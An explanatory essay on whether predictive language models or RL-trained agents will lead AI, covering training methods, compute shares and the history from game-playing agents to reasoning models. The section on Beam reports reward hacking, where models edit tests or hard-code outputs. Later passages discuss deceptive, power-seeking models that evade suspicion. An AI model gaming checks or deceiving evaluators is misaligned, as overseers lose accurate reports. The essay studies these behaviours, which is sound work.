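# Will Predictive Language Models Stay Ahead of Agents Trained by Reinforcement Learning?

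## Training by prediction and training by reward

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it by prediction. The model takes in part of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and a training program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions, a person or a program scores the outcome, and training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, was trained only by RL. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are hybrid systems, which learn first from text and then from reward.

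Language models took the lead in AI from game-playing agents, and forecasters ask whether they will keep it over the next two to ten years. The answer affects the pace of progress, because prediction and reinforcement learning (RL) turn computing power into ability at different rates, and a trend measured under one may not hold under the other. It also affects which abilities models gain. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) hypothesizes that RL produces great depth in the areas a developer chooses to train, while prediction on internet text improves models across thousands of subjects that nobody chose to target.

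The training method may also affect what an AI system aims at. A system that learned from human writing may adopt the aims of the people and characters in it, whereas RL strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that prediction gives a model a repertoire of characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users meet. They leave open whether a trained model also has some source of agency outside that character, and whether more training could change the answer.

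### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and Beam, the model in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has one of about 152,000. During training, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability at each position in a document. The loss at that position is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually appears there. The loss is zero if p is 1, and each halving of p adds one bit.

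Take a small model and the sentence "two plus three equals five", with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Loss in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| two | 1/64 | 6 |
| plus | 1/16 | 4 |
| three | 1/8 | 3 |
| equals | 1/2 | 1 |
| five | 1/4 | 2 |

The losses total 16 bits over five tokens, so the next-token loss, which is their average, is 3.2 bits per token. The training program calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect this average, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. If this raises the probability of "five" from 1/4 to 1/2, the loss on that token falls to 1 bit and the average falls to 3.0. The program then repeats the process on the next batch of text. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens this way. Reflection reports the loss in bits per byte rather than per token, which allows a fair comparison between models that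 split text differently.

Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct answers. Achieving low loss requires more than knowing which words go together. As Marks and colleagues point out, a model needs some grasp of long multiplication to correctly continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. They also give the start of a story in which a woman wants a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he has been seeking himself. To predict well what comes next, a model has to take his motives into account.

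### Acting for reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary of RL with the example of a thermostat. The state is the room temperature. The possible actions are turning the heater on or off, and the policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The reward is 1 for every step at which the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount on later ones. If three steps bring rewards of 0, 1 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71.

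A language model already has the form of a policy: the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Give the small model the prompt "two plus three equals" and let the episode end after one token. Suppose it answers "five" with probability 1/4, "six" with 1/2 and "seven" with 1/4, and that "five" earns a reward of 1 and anything else 0. The expected return is then 1/4. Policy-gradient methods raise it by following this formula:

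∇J = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

J is the expected return, and ∇J is the change to the parameters that increases it fastest. E is an average over episodes that the policy itself produces, and R is the return of an episode. ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change to the parameters that would make action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. The procedure therefore samples some episodes, computes the return of each, and makes the actions in each episode more likely in proportion to its return.

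If the small model samples "six", R is 0 and the model doesn't change. If it samples "five", R is 1. In the simplest model, each answer has one adjustable number, and the answer's probability is proportional to e raised to that number. After the model samples "five", a step of size 1 adds 0.75 to the number for "five" and subtracts 0.5 from the number for "six" and 0.25 from the number for "seven". The probability of "five" rises from 0.25 to about 0.52.

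Practical methods also subtract a baseline from each reward, such as the average reward over several attempts at the same prompt. If one of four attempts is right, it counts +0.75 and each wrong one counts −0.25, so wrong answers also affect training. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every difference is zero and the prompt has no effect. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

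The two kinds of training are mathematically similar. Both follow the gradient of the log-probability of tokens, but prediction takes the tokens from a document and weights them equally, while RL takes them from the model's own attempt and weights them based on the reward.

The two methods can still produce very different behaviour. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains maximum likelihood, the principle behind the next-token loss, with a coin that comes up heads 17 times in 20 tosses. The probability of heads that makes this result most likely is 17/20, or 0.85, and a model that learned to predict the tosses would give heads that probability. If the coin really has that bias and a policy is rewarded with 1 for each toss it calls correctly, calling heads 85% of the time earns 0.745 per toss on average, while calling heads every time earns 0.85. RL therefore pushes the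 policy towards always calling heads. Prediction reproduces the spread of the data, including its rare cases and mistakes, while RL concentrates on what scores best, whether or not it appears in the data.

The signals also differ in how often they arrive. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that, for most of pretraining, each token gives a model at most about 3 bits of new information. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per episode, and an episode of long reasoning can exceed 10,000 tokens. The initiative cautions that a model may learn less than either maximum. It also notes that rewards for partial success can carry more than one bit, and that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, unlike the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

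### The stages of a modern language model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of data. Beam's pretraining data was roughly 35% English web pages, 35% computer code and 24% science and mathematics, with the rest mostly web pages in other languages. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert notes that a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions look like that.

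All training after pretraining is called post-training, although some developers, including Reflection, insert a "midtraining" stage on selected data. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen examples. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model on them with the same next-token loss, counting only the response tokens. Lambert considers about a million examples enough for a strong start. This is still training by prediction, but the data now consists of answers that someone selected.

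Nobody can write down a formula for qualities such as tact or clarity, so RL from human preferences (usually called RLHF, for "human feedback") relies on people's judgments instead. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to score responses in a way that fits those choices. It usually does this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A response that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient method or something similar updates the language model to earn higher scores.

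The score only approximates what people want, and hard optimisation will find responses that score well without being better. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values. Lambert associates this stage of training mainly with style and subtle preferences. It acts on whole responses, whereas fine-tuning acts on single tokens, and it also pushes the model away from bad responses, which imitating good examples does not do directly.

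RL with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a check that a program can run. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduced the whole training sequence on a small scale in chess, leaving out the human preferences. They pretrained small models on the moves of human games and fine-tuned them on written-out lines of possible play, each followed by the best line. Then they applied RL on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise, so a model that found three correct moves and missed the fourth scored 0. Pretraining on human games favours the moves that people tend to play, but the puzzle reward doesn't depend on how common a move is.

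At full scale, the tasks are longer and the model becomes an agentic system, which takes many steps towards a goal and responds to the results of its actions. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, gives figures from one day of a training run at Microsoft AI. The median episode took 7 minutes and one turn for mathematics and science, but 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering.

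Reflection AI trained Beam on nearly a million verifiable tasks filtered from several million. Many of the programming tasks began as real changes to existing software. Agents wrote tests for the new behaviour, and Reflection kept a task only if the tests failed before the change and passed after it. But a model can pass by editing the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs, which is known as reward hacking. Reflection had another model inspect the solutions that passed, set the correctness score to zero for those it flagged, and updated the inspection rules during the run as new forms of reward hacking appeared. RL rewards whatever the check measures, so the developer has to keep the check close to the result it wants.

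### Training compute and inference compute

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. They commonly estimate that pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token, so pretraining it on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

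Inference compute is the compute used to run the finished model. Inference doesn't require calculating adjustments to the model's parameters, so the same approximation gives two FLOP per active parameter, or about 47 billion FLOP for each token that Beam writes. A reply of 10,000 tokens takes around 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute used in the training run. But pretraining happens once, while every request requires more inference. Once Beam had written about 71 trillion tokens for users, inference would have used as much compute as pretraining did.

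In RL, the model has to run just as it does in use to produce each episode, but this counts as training compute because the episode is then used to update the parameters. Beam's main RL run generated over 100 million episodes in four weeks on about 10,500 chips. Pretraining had taken slightly less time on 6,144 chips of the same type.

More compute can raise performance both in training and at inference. Beam has a reasoning effort setting that controls how many tokens it may use to work through a problem before it must finish. With the setting held at 512, further training raised the share of tasks Beam solved at the first attempt on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, from 35% when the RL run was 79% complete to 41% at the end. The finished model also did better as the effort setting rose to 512, because it could use more compute at inference.

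Forecasters disagree about how far RL shifts costs from training to use. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that most further gains from RL will require models to write far more reasoning tokens per task, which makes each use more expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast, and that there is little data on how RL scales.

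## What it would mean for one kind of system to lead

Whether predictors are still ahead depends on whether hybrid systems count as predictors or agents. In 2024, *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, credited RL with refuting critics who called language models "glorified autocomplete". The RL it describes improves language models, though the title suggests that something else will replace them. A forecaster has to say whether they mean replacement or improvement.

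One can classify a system as a predictor or an agent by its training signal, its behavior, or its internal computation. A base model falls in the same category under all three criteria, but many other systems do not.

### Training signal, behaviour and internal computation

By training signal, a system is a predictor if training only raised the probability it gives to data, and an agent if RL shaped it. The form of the loss cannot settle which of these happened. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained AlphaZero to minimise this quantity:

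l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's forecast of a game's result, and z is the actual result (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win). For each move a, pₐ is the probability the network gives it, and πₐ is the probability given by a search through possible continuations. The last term only keeps the parameters θ small. The other two terms measure prediction errors, and the logarithmic one has the same form as the next-token loss.

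AlphaZero is still a case of RL because its training targets, z and π, come from its own games. The network starts with random parameters. As it plays against itself, the search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, the network learns to match the search, and the improved network plays the next games. Pretraining a language model has no such loop, because the text stays the same whatever the model predicts. Training counts as RL when the system's own actions produce the data it learns from and the outcome of those actions determines what it learns.

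Judged by behaviour, every agentic system counts as an agent, however it was trained. Behaviour is easy to observe but hard to interpret. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move one step at a time through small text mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. In mazes with a key but no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. That could reflect a second goal, or a habit learned from texts in which keys matter. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system may fail because its abilities are weak, not because it lacks a goal, and that a system with bad goals may behave well when doing so serves those goals.

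They therefore also trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information out of a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal, as well as a plan several moves long. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. Probes can help researchers tell whether a bad move came from a mistaken picture of the maze or from a poor choice.

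A plan inside the network does not prove that the network is an agent, since a predictor that imitates a navigator also needs a plan. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists several kinds of system that a pretrained language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator of human characters, an agent that tries to minimise its own loss, and a deceptive agent that seeks power. The paper concentrates on the possibility that it is a predictive model of the world. Such a model infers what state of the world probably produced the text so far and predicts the text that would come next in that world. It makes each prediction as accurate as it can and never chooses an output to make later predictions easier. An agent has preferences about the future and chooses its outputs for their consequences.

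### A test for telling predictors from agents

Hubinger and colleagues care about the distinction because they expect predictors to be easier to make safe. Their account leads to a test that requires no access to the network's internals. Researchers can tell an AI assistant what other helpful AIs tend to do in some situation and see how much its behaviour shifts to match. If the assistant works by predicting what a helpful AI would say, its behaviour should shift. An agent that is trying to help the user should shift less, because it isn't aiming to resemble other systems.

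Suppose an assistant asks a clarifying question in response to 30% of vague requests, and someone convinces it that 90% of helpful AIs would ask one. A pure predictor of helpful AIs would move to about 90%. An agent that had judged such questions a waste of the user's time might move to 40%, since what other helpful AIs do is some evidence of what helps. These numbers are invented, and no particular size of shift separates predictors from agents, so the test can only rank models as more or less like predictors. It also fails if the model doubts the information.

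In another version of the test, the tester fills the prompt with examples of the model behaving badly. A predictor should continue the bad behavior, because the examples suggest that the text is a record of a bad assistant, while an agent with good aims should behave well regardless.

Two experiments from 2026 come close to these tests. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time when the participants were unlabelled and 17.4% of the time when they were labelled as fellow AIs. A model that predicts AI behaviour should shift in this direction. But arbitrary labels also had an effect. Models assigned to a "blue" group adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time when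 it came from a blue majority and 4.2% when it came from a green one. The colours carry no information about what helpful AIs do, so the shift towards fellow AIs may reflect a general response to group labels. Asking the models to reason before answering cut the rate for unlabelled participants from 13.3% to 6.7%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, ran an experiment closer to the version with bad examples. They put eight pieces of reckless advice into the prompt, either as sample answers from an assistant or as documents to consult, and then asked the models about other subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30 to 32 percentage points more often after the sample answers than after the documents. The gap was smaller for Grok 4.1 and absent for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5.

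By this test, Gemini is more like a predictor than GPT-5.5 is. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following could also explain their results, since a model that follows a harmful pattern will give harmful answers. A model with strong training against harmful output might also resist the examples without being an agent in any deeper sense.

Hubinger and colleagues also propose asking a model directly about signs of agency, such as whether it wants money or what it would do if people wanted to shut it down. They caution that a predictor will show more of these signs if its prompt or fine-tuning leads it to imitate an agent. They suggest comparing the answers with human answers, because a model that seems much more agentic than people is probably not just predicting a person. But it might be predicting a highly agentic system other than a person, and a deceptive model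 could give answers that avoid suspicion.

### Seven hard cases

The criteria give these verdicts on seven kinds of system:

| System | Training signal | Behaviour | Internal computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Predictor | Predictor | Probably a predictor |
| Base model in a loop with tools | Predictor | Agent | Probably a predictor imitating an agent |
| Chatbot trained on human preferences | Both | Weak agent, mostly giving single replies | Disputed |
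| Coding agent with heavy RL | Both | Agent | Disputed, with a stronger case for an agent |
| AlphaZero | Agent | Agent within one game | Agent that uses predictions |
| Robot trained by imitation | Predictor | Agent | Unclear |
| World model used for planning | Predictor | Agent | Predictor inside a planning program |

A base model can act as an agent without further training. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave the language model PaLM-540B one or two worked examples in its prompt. The model wrote out its reasoning and then an action, a program carried out the action and added the result to the text, and the model continued from there. Its success rate was higher than that of systems trained by imitation or RL on 1,000 to 100,000 task instances, by 34 percentage points on a text-based game of household tasks and by 10 points on a shopping website.

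A robot trained by imitation learns to predict which movement a human operator made in each recorded situation. But when it runs, it carries out the movements it predicts, which changes what it sees next.

A world model can also guide action without having learned from reward. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) pretrained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict hidden parts of each clip. Using less than 62 hours of robot video, they then trained a second network to predict how a scene changes when a robot arm makes a given movement. This network only predicts, so the goal comes from a separate planning program and a picture of the desired result. To move an object, the program uses the network to predict the outcomes of possible movements, starts on the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture, then plans again from a new image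 of the scene.

RL can also improve prediction. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained with RL to predict how computer environments respond. On command-line tasks, the forecasts it made while reasoning about what would happen next were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9% before this training. The model used such forecasts to reject unworkable plans before trying them.

The chatbot is harder to place, because RL from human preferences often penalises drift from the starting model. If β is the strength of this penalty, the policy that best balances the reward r against it is:

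π(x) = π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z

Here π₀(x) is the probability of response x before RL, and Z makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood. So RL might only condition a predictor, much as a prompt does, although Hubinger and colleagues consider it highly uncertain whether real preference training works this way.

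Suppose a response starts with a probability of 10% and earns a reward of 1, while every other response earns 0. Its probability rises to about 45% if the penalty weight β is 0.5, and above 99.9% if β is 0.1. Because the reward can overwhelm the original probabilities when the penalty is weak, the case for calling a coding agent a predictor weakens after a long RL run with little or no penalty.

Some evidence counts against the view that post-trained models are still pure predictors. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that broke off just before the result of a coin toss. Heads would lead to a simple probability problem, and tails to a request for help with mass harm. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants, its base model usually gave each result a probability of around 50%, as a good predictor of coin tosses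 should. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant character's preferences may affect everything the network writes. If so, the network would be a modified predictor without goals of its own.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that post-trained models also process their own writing differently. Their next-token probabilities are less spread out on text they wrote themselves, with entropy three to four times lower. In the language model OLMo-3, the difference between its own text and other models' text was essentially absent after pretraining, appeared after supervised fine-tuning and grew with RL. This change looks like a step towards agency and began before any RL, so separating predictive models from agents by training signal would misclassify it.

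The training signal is nevertheless the most practical basis for a forecast. Developers know how they trained a system and can measure how much compute they used for each method, while researchers still disagree about how to detect a goal inside a network.

### Four senses of leading

A kind of system can lead in general ability, in the training compute it receives, in how widely it is used, or in a single domain. A system that leads in one of these ways often doesn't lead in the others. A cheap model may attract more users than a stronger one, and a developer may spend heavily on a method that works less well than expected. AlphaZero led in particular games without leading in general ability. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the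 chess network cannot play Go well.

General ability, meaning performance across a wide range of intellectual and practical tasks, is closest to what people usually mean by the lead in AI. Based on the training of the system that has the most of it, there are four possible outcomes:

1. Pure predictors lead. The best system learned only by prediction, which includes imitating chosen examples.
2. Hybrids lead, with prediction as the larger part. The best system had both pretraining and RL, and its RL share, the fraction of its training compute spent on RL, is below one half.
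3. Hybrids lead, with RL as the larger part. The RL share is one half or more.
4. RL from scratch leads. The best system started from a random network and learned by RL, without pretraining on human data.

The boundary at one half is a convention. The share of compute used for RL doesn't measure how much RL improved the model, and a small amount of RL might supply most of a system's skill at long tasks. Many developers also don't publish the split, so outsiders may know which system is best without knowing which of the two hybrid outcomes has occurred. A pure predictor also doesn't have to be a language model. If a video model like V-JEPA 2 became the most capable system, the leader would be a predictor but not a language model.

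The answer could also depend on whether we choose the end of 2028 or about 2035. The end of 2028 is about two years away, so a new method would have to develop quickly to lead by then. About 2035 is near the far end of the ten-year range, which leaves time for methods that barely work today to improve. Hybrids could lead on both dates, with their RL share rising above one half in between.

### How both sides can be right about one system

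If a system built like Reflection AI's Beam became the most capable in the world, someone could correctly say that language models still lead, because Beam began by learning to predict text and still writes one token at a time.

But Beam's main RL run also took more chip-time than its pretraining, and the finished model works as an agent on long software tasks, so someone else could correctly say that agents trained by RL have overtaken models trained only to predict. The two people would agree about how Beam was built and what it can do, and differ only in which part of its training they name it after. They would disagree about the future if one expected the best system of 2028 to have an RL share below one half and the other expected a higher share, or if only one expected RL from scratch to lead by about 2035.

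## How language models overtook game-playing agents, and how reinforcement learning returned

Between 2013 and 2019, the most celebrated AI systems learned to play games through RL. Language models trained to predict text began to overtake them in 2020. Since late 2024, developers have also trained these models with increasing amounts of RL.

### The game-playing agents

The AI company DeepMind began with Atari video games. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues gave a network only the screen pixels and the score. The network estimated how much discounted reward would follow each joystick action, and the agent usually took the action with the highest estimate. Training then moved the estimate for that action towards the reward the agent received plus the highest estimate for the next screen.

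The agent reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of 49 games. It had trained on each game for the equivalent of 38 days, while the tester had practised each for about two hours. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, the agent scored zero because it never came across a reward to learn from.

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict human moves. DeepMind trained a network on 30 million positions from human games until it could predict the next move 57% of the time. Reinforcement learning through self-play then produced a version that won more than 80% of its games against the first one. AlphaZero used no human games and still became stronger, but it needed 44 million games of chess against itself, about 200 times as many as a person would play at ten games a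 day for 60 years.

DeepMind went back to human data for the video game StarCraft II. Its agent AlphaStar surpassed 84% of ranked players after learning to imitate recorded games, and 99.8% after training with RL. OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, trained OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played the video game Dota 2, without human games.

| System | Human data | Practice | Result |
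| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atari agent (2015) | None | 38 days of play per game | Close to or above human level in 29 of 49 games |
| AlphaGo (2016) | 30 million Go positions | Over 30 million games | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | None | 44 million games of chess | Unbeaten in 100 games against Stockfish |
| AlphaStar (2019) | 971,000 games | Up to 200 years of play per agent in an early version | Above 99.8% of ranked players |
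| OpenAI Five (2019) | None | 45,000 years of play | Beat the world champions 2–0 |

Very little of this skill carried over to anything else. DeepMind trained a new network for every Atari game, and OpenAI Five could play only 17 of Dota 2's more than 100 characters. Even small changes to a game could make an agent fail. *Schema Networks* (Kansky et al., 2017) trained an agent on Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. The agent played far worse when the paddle was moved up slightly.

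The training method was general. OpenAI used the same algorithm and code to train OpenAI Five and to teach a robot hand to turn a block, but the hand's network had to start from scratch.

### Why prediction on broad text overtook them

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned only to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues tested it on dozens of tasks without changing its parameters. They put a description of the task and a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model continued the text. It could translate, answer trivia questions, unscramble words and get about 80% of three-digit additions right. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17, so the model was mostly not reciting answers it had seen.

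Extra compute only partly explains why language models overtook game-playing agents. GPT-3's pretraining took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and the updates to OpenAI Five's network took about 6.7 × 10²², roughly a fifth as much. With five times the compute, OpenAI Five would probably have played Dota better but still been unable to translate a sentence.

The main difference was in what the training objective rewarded. A network trained on Dota earns reward only for what helps it win at Dota, while one trained on web text can lower its loss by learning about almost any subject. Predicting text therefore trained a model on thousands of tasks, and nobody had to build a simulator or write a scoring rule for any of them. People could also describe a new task to a language model in words, but they had no such way to explain a new game to AlphaZero.

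This history doesn't show that RL can't produce general ability. OpenAI never trained OpenAI Five in a world as varied as the internet, so comparing it with language models can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the data.

GPT-3's accuracy on addition fell to about 25% at four digits, and the model often didn't do what users wanted. OpenAI addressed the second problem with RL from human preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. For the largest model, the RL stage took 60 petaflop/s-days (each is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) and pretraining took 3,640, so RL was about 1.6% of the total. For the next two years, RL was used mainly to make predictors easier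 to use.

### The return of reinforcement learning

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it with large-scale RL to improve that reasoning, and reported that the model learned to notice its mistakes and try other approaches. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, solved 12%. OpenAI also found that o1 improved with more RL and with more time spent reasoning. o1 cost more to use than GPT-4o, because OpenAI charged six times as much per token and billed users for the reasoning tokens as well.

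OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, that December. The ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. A preview version of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much inference compute. According to Ord, o3 had about ten times as much RL training as o1.

OpenAI kept the details of its method secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar one in January 2025. DeepSeek applied RL directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3, without first training it on examples of good reasoning. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers. A program rewarded correct final answers and working code, as well as putting the reasoning in the required place. Training then made the higher-scoring answers in each group more likely. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to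 71% on the same AIME during training, and its answers grew longer although the program did not reward length.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and ran RL on reasoning tasks. It then collected about 800,000 good answers for another round of fine-tuning and finished with more RL. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, about the same as o1.

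DeepSeek later put the cost of R1 and R1-Zero at $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the V3 model. These figures exclude earlier research and failed experiments. RL was cheap partly because V3 could already solve some of the problems. A randomly initialized network would almost never solve a contest problem, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from, like the Atari agent in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

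OpenAI's models give some idea of how much the new training added. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, claim that o1, o3 and the first GPT-5 models all use the same base model as GPT-4o. OpenAI's own measurements fit this for o1 and o3, whose pretraining losses are 0.904 and 0.902, against 0.904 for GPT-4o. These figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026. On an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmarks, GPT-4o scores 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. GPT-4.5, a much larger model without the new reasoning training, has a lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137.

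The later models also use more inference compute, so training produced only part of the gain. But Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* points out that o1 did not need a much larger training run. A second stage that used little compute had improved the model more than a much larger first stage did.

The effect may also be visible across the industry. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on a similar index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. OpenAI introduced o1 five months later, so either the estimated date is too early or RL on reasoning isn't the whole explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist attributes the change to OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic was then taking the same step to large-scale RL, a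 year after OpenAI.

### How large the RL share has become

Developers have published few figures on how they divide compute between pretraining and RL. Some of the figures in circulation are disclosures by the developer and others are outside estimates:

| Model | Figure | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 with human-preference training (2022) | RL about 1.6% of training FLOP | Disclosure |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Reasoning training about 5% of chip-hours | Disclosure |
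| Typical reasoning models, early 2025 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP of reasoning training | Mostly outside estimates |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Post-training probably under 5% of pretraining compute | Outside estimate |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Less total compute than GPT-4.5, with more of it in post-training | Outside estimate |
| Composer 1.5 | Post-training above 50% of compute | Disclosure |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | Developer's own training about 85% of compute | Reported, origin disputed |
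| Beam (2026) | Main RL run about 63% of chip-time | Calculated from disclosures |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ FLOP in total, with no split | Disclosure |

The early 2025 range comes from Epoch AI, as reported in The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. The largest training run at the time, for xAI's Grok 3, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 100 times as much as a typical reasoning stage, so reasoning training had room to grow rapidly. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* considers a scenario in which developers keep making jumps like the one from o1 to o3. If each jump multiplies the compute by ten, two jumps take a reasoning stage from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

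GPT-5 is probably one such jump. Ord finds that its results fit another tenfold increase in RL compute over o3. If all three models shared a base and o1's RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining, o3's would have used 10% and GPT-5's 100%, raising RL's share of total training compute from 1% to 9% to 50%. The 1% starting figure is hypothetical, and OpenAI has not published the real one.

Total training compute fell at the same time. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI chose to scale up post-training on a smaller model. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news site Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining if it had followed the pattern of earlier versions. Epoch's Josh You believes OpenAI was disappointed with GPT-4.5 because a smaller Anthropic model was better at coding.

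Other developers scaled up post-training more slowly. Besides the figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models used around 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, gave the clearest disclosure of a high share of compute going to post-training. *Introducing Composer 1.5* states that the company scaled RL 20 times further on the same base model as before, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining that base model. It doesn't give the amount of compute for either stage or separate RL from the rest of post-training.

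The 85% figure for Composer 2.5 is less certain. *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter article, presents it as the share of compute that went to Cursor's own post-training and RL. Digital Applied (2026) describes it as an estimate by the training company DataCamp. The text of Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* doesn't include the figure, but it does mention continued pretraining, a further round of prediction on selected data. If the 85% includes this work, the RL share is lower than 85%.

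A high share can also mean that the base model took relatively little compute to train. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Digital Applied reports that K2.5's predecessor, K2, uses 32 billion parameters per token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If this were the other 15% of the compute, Cursor would have added around 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. K2.5 had more pretraining than K2, so Cursor's real amount would be higher, but a run of that size is still much smaller than Grok 3's.

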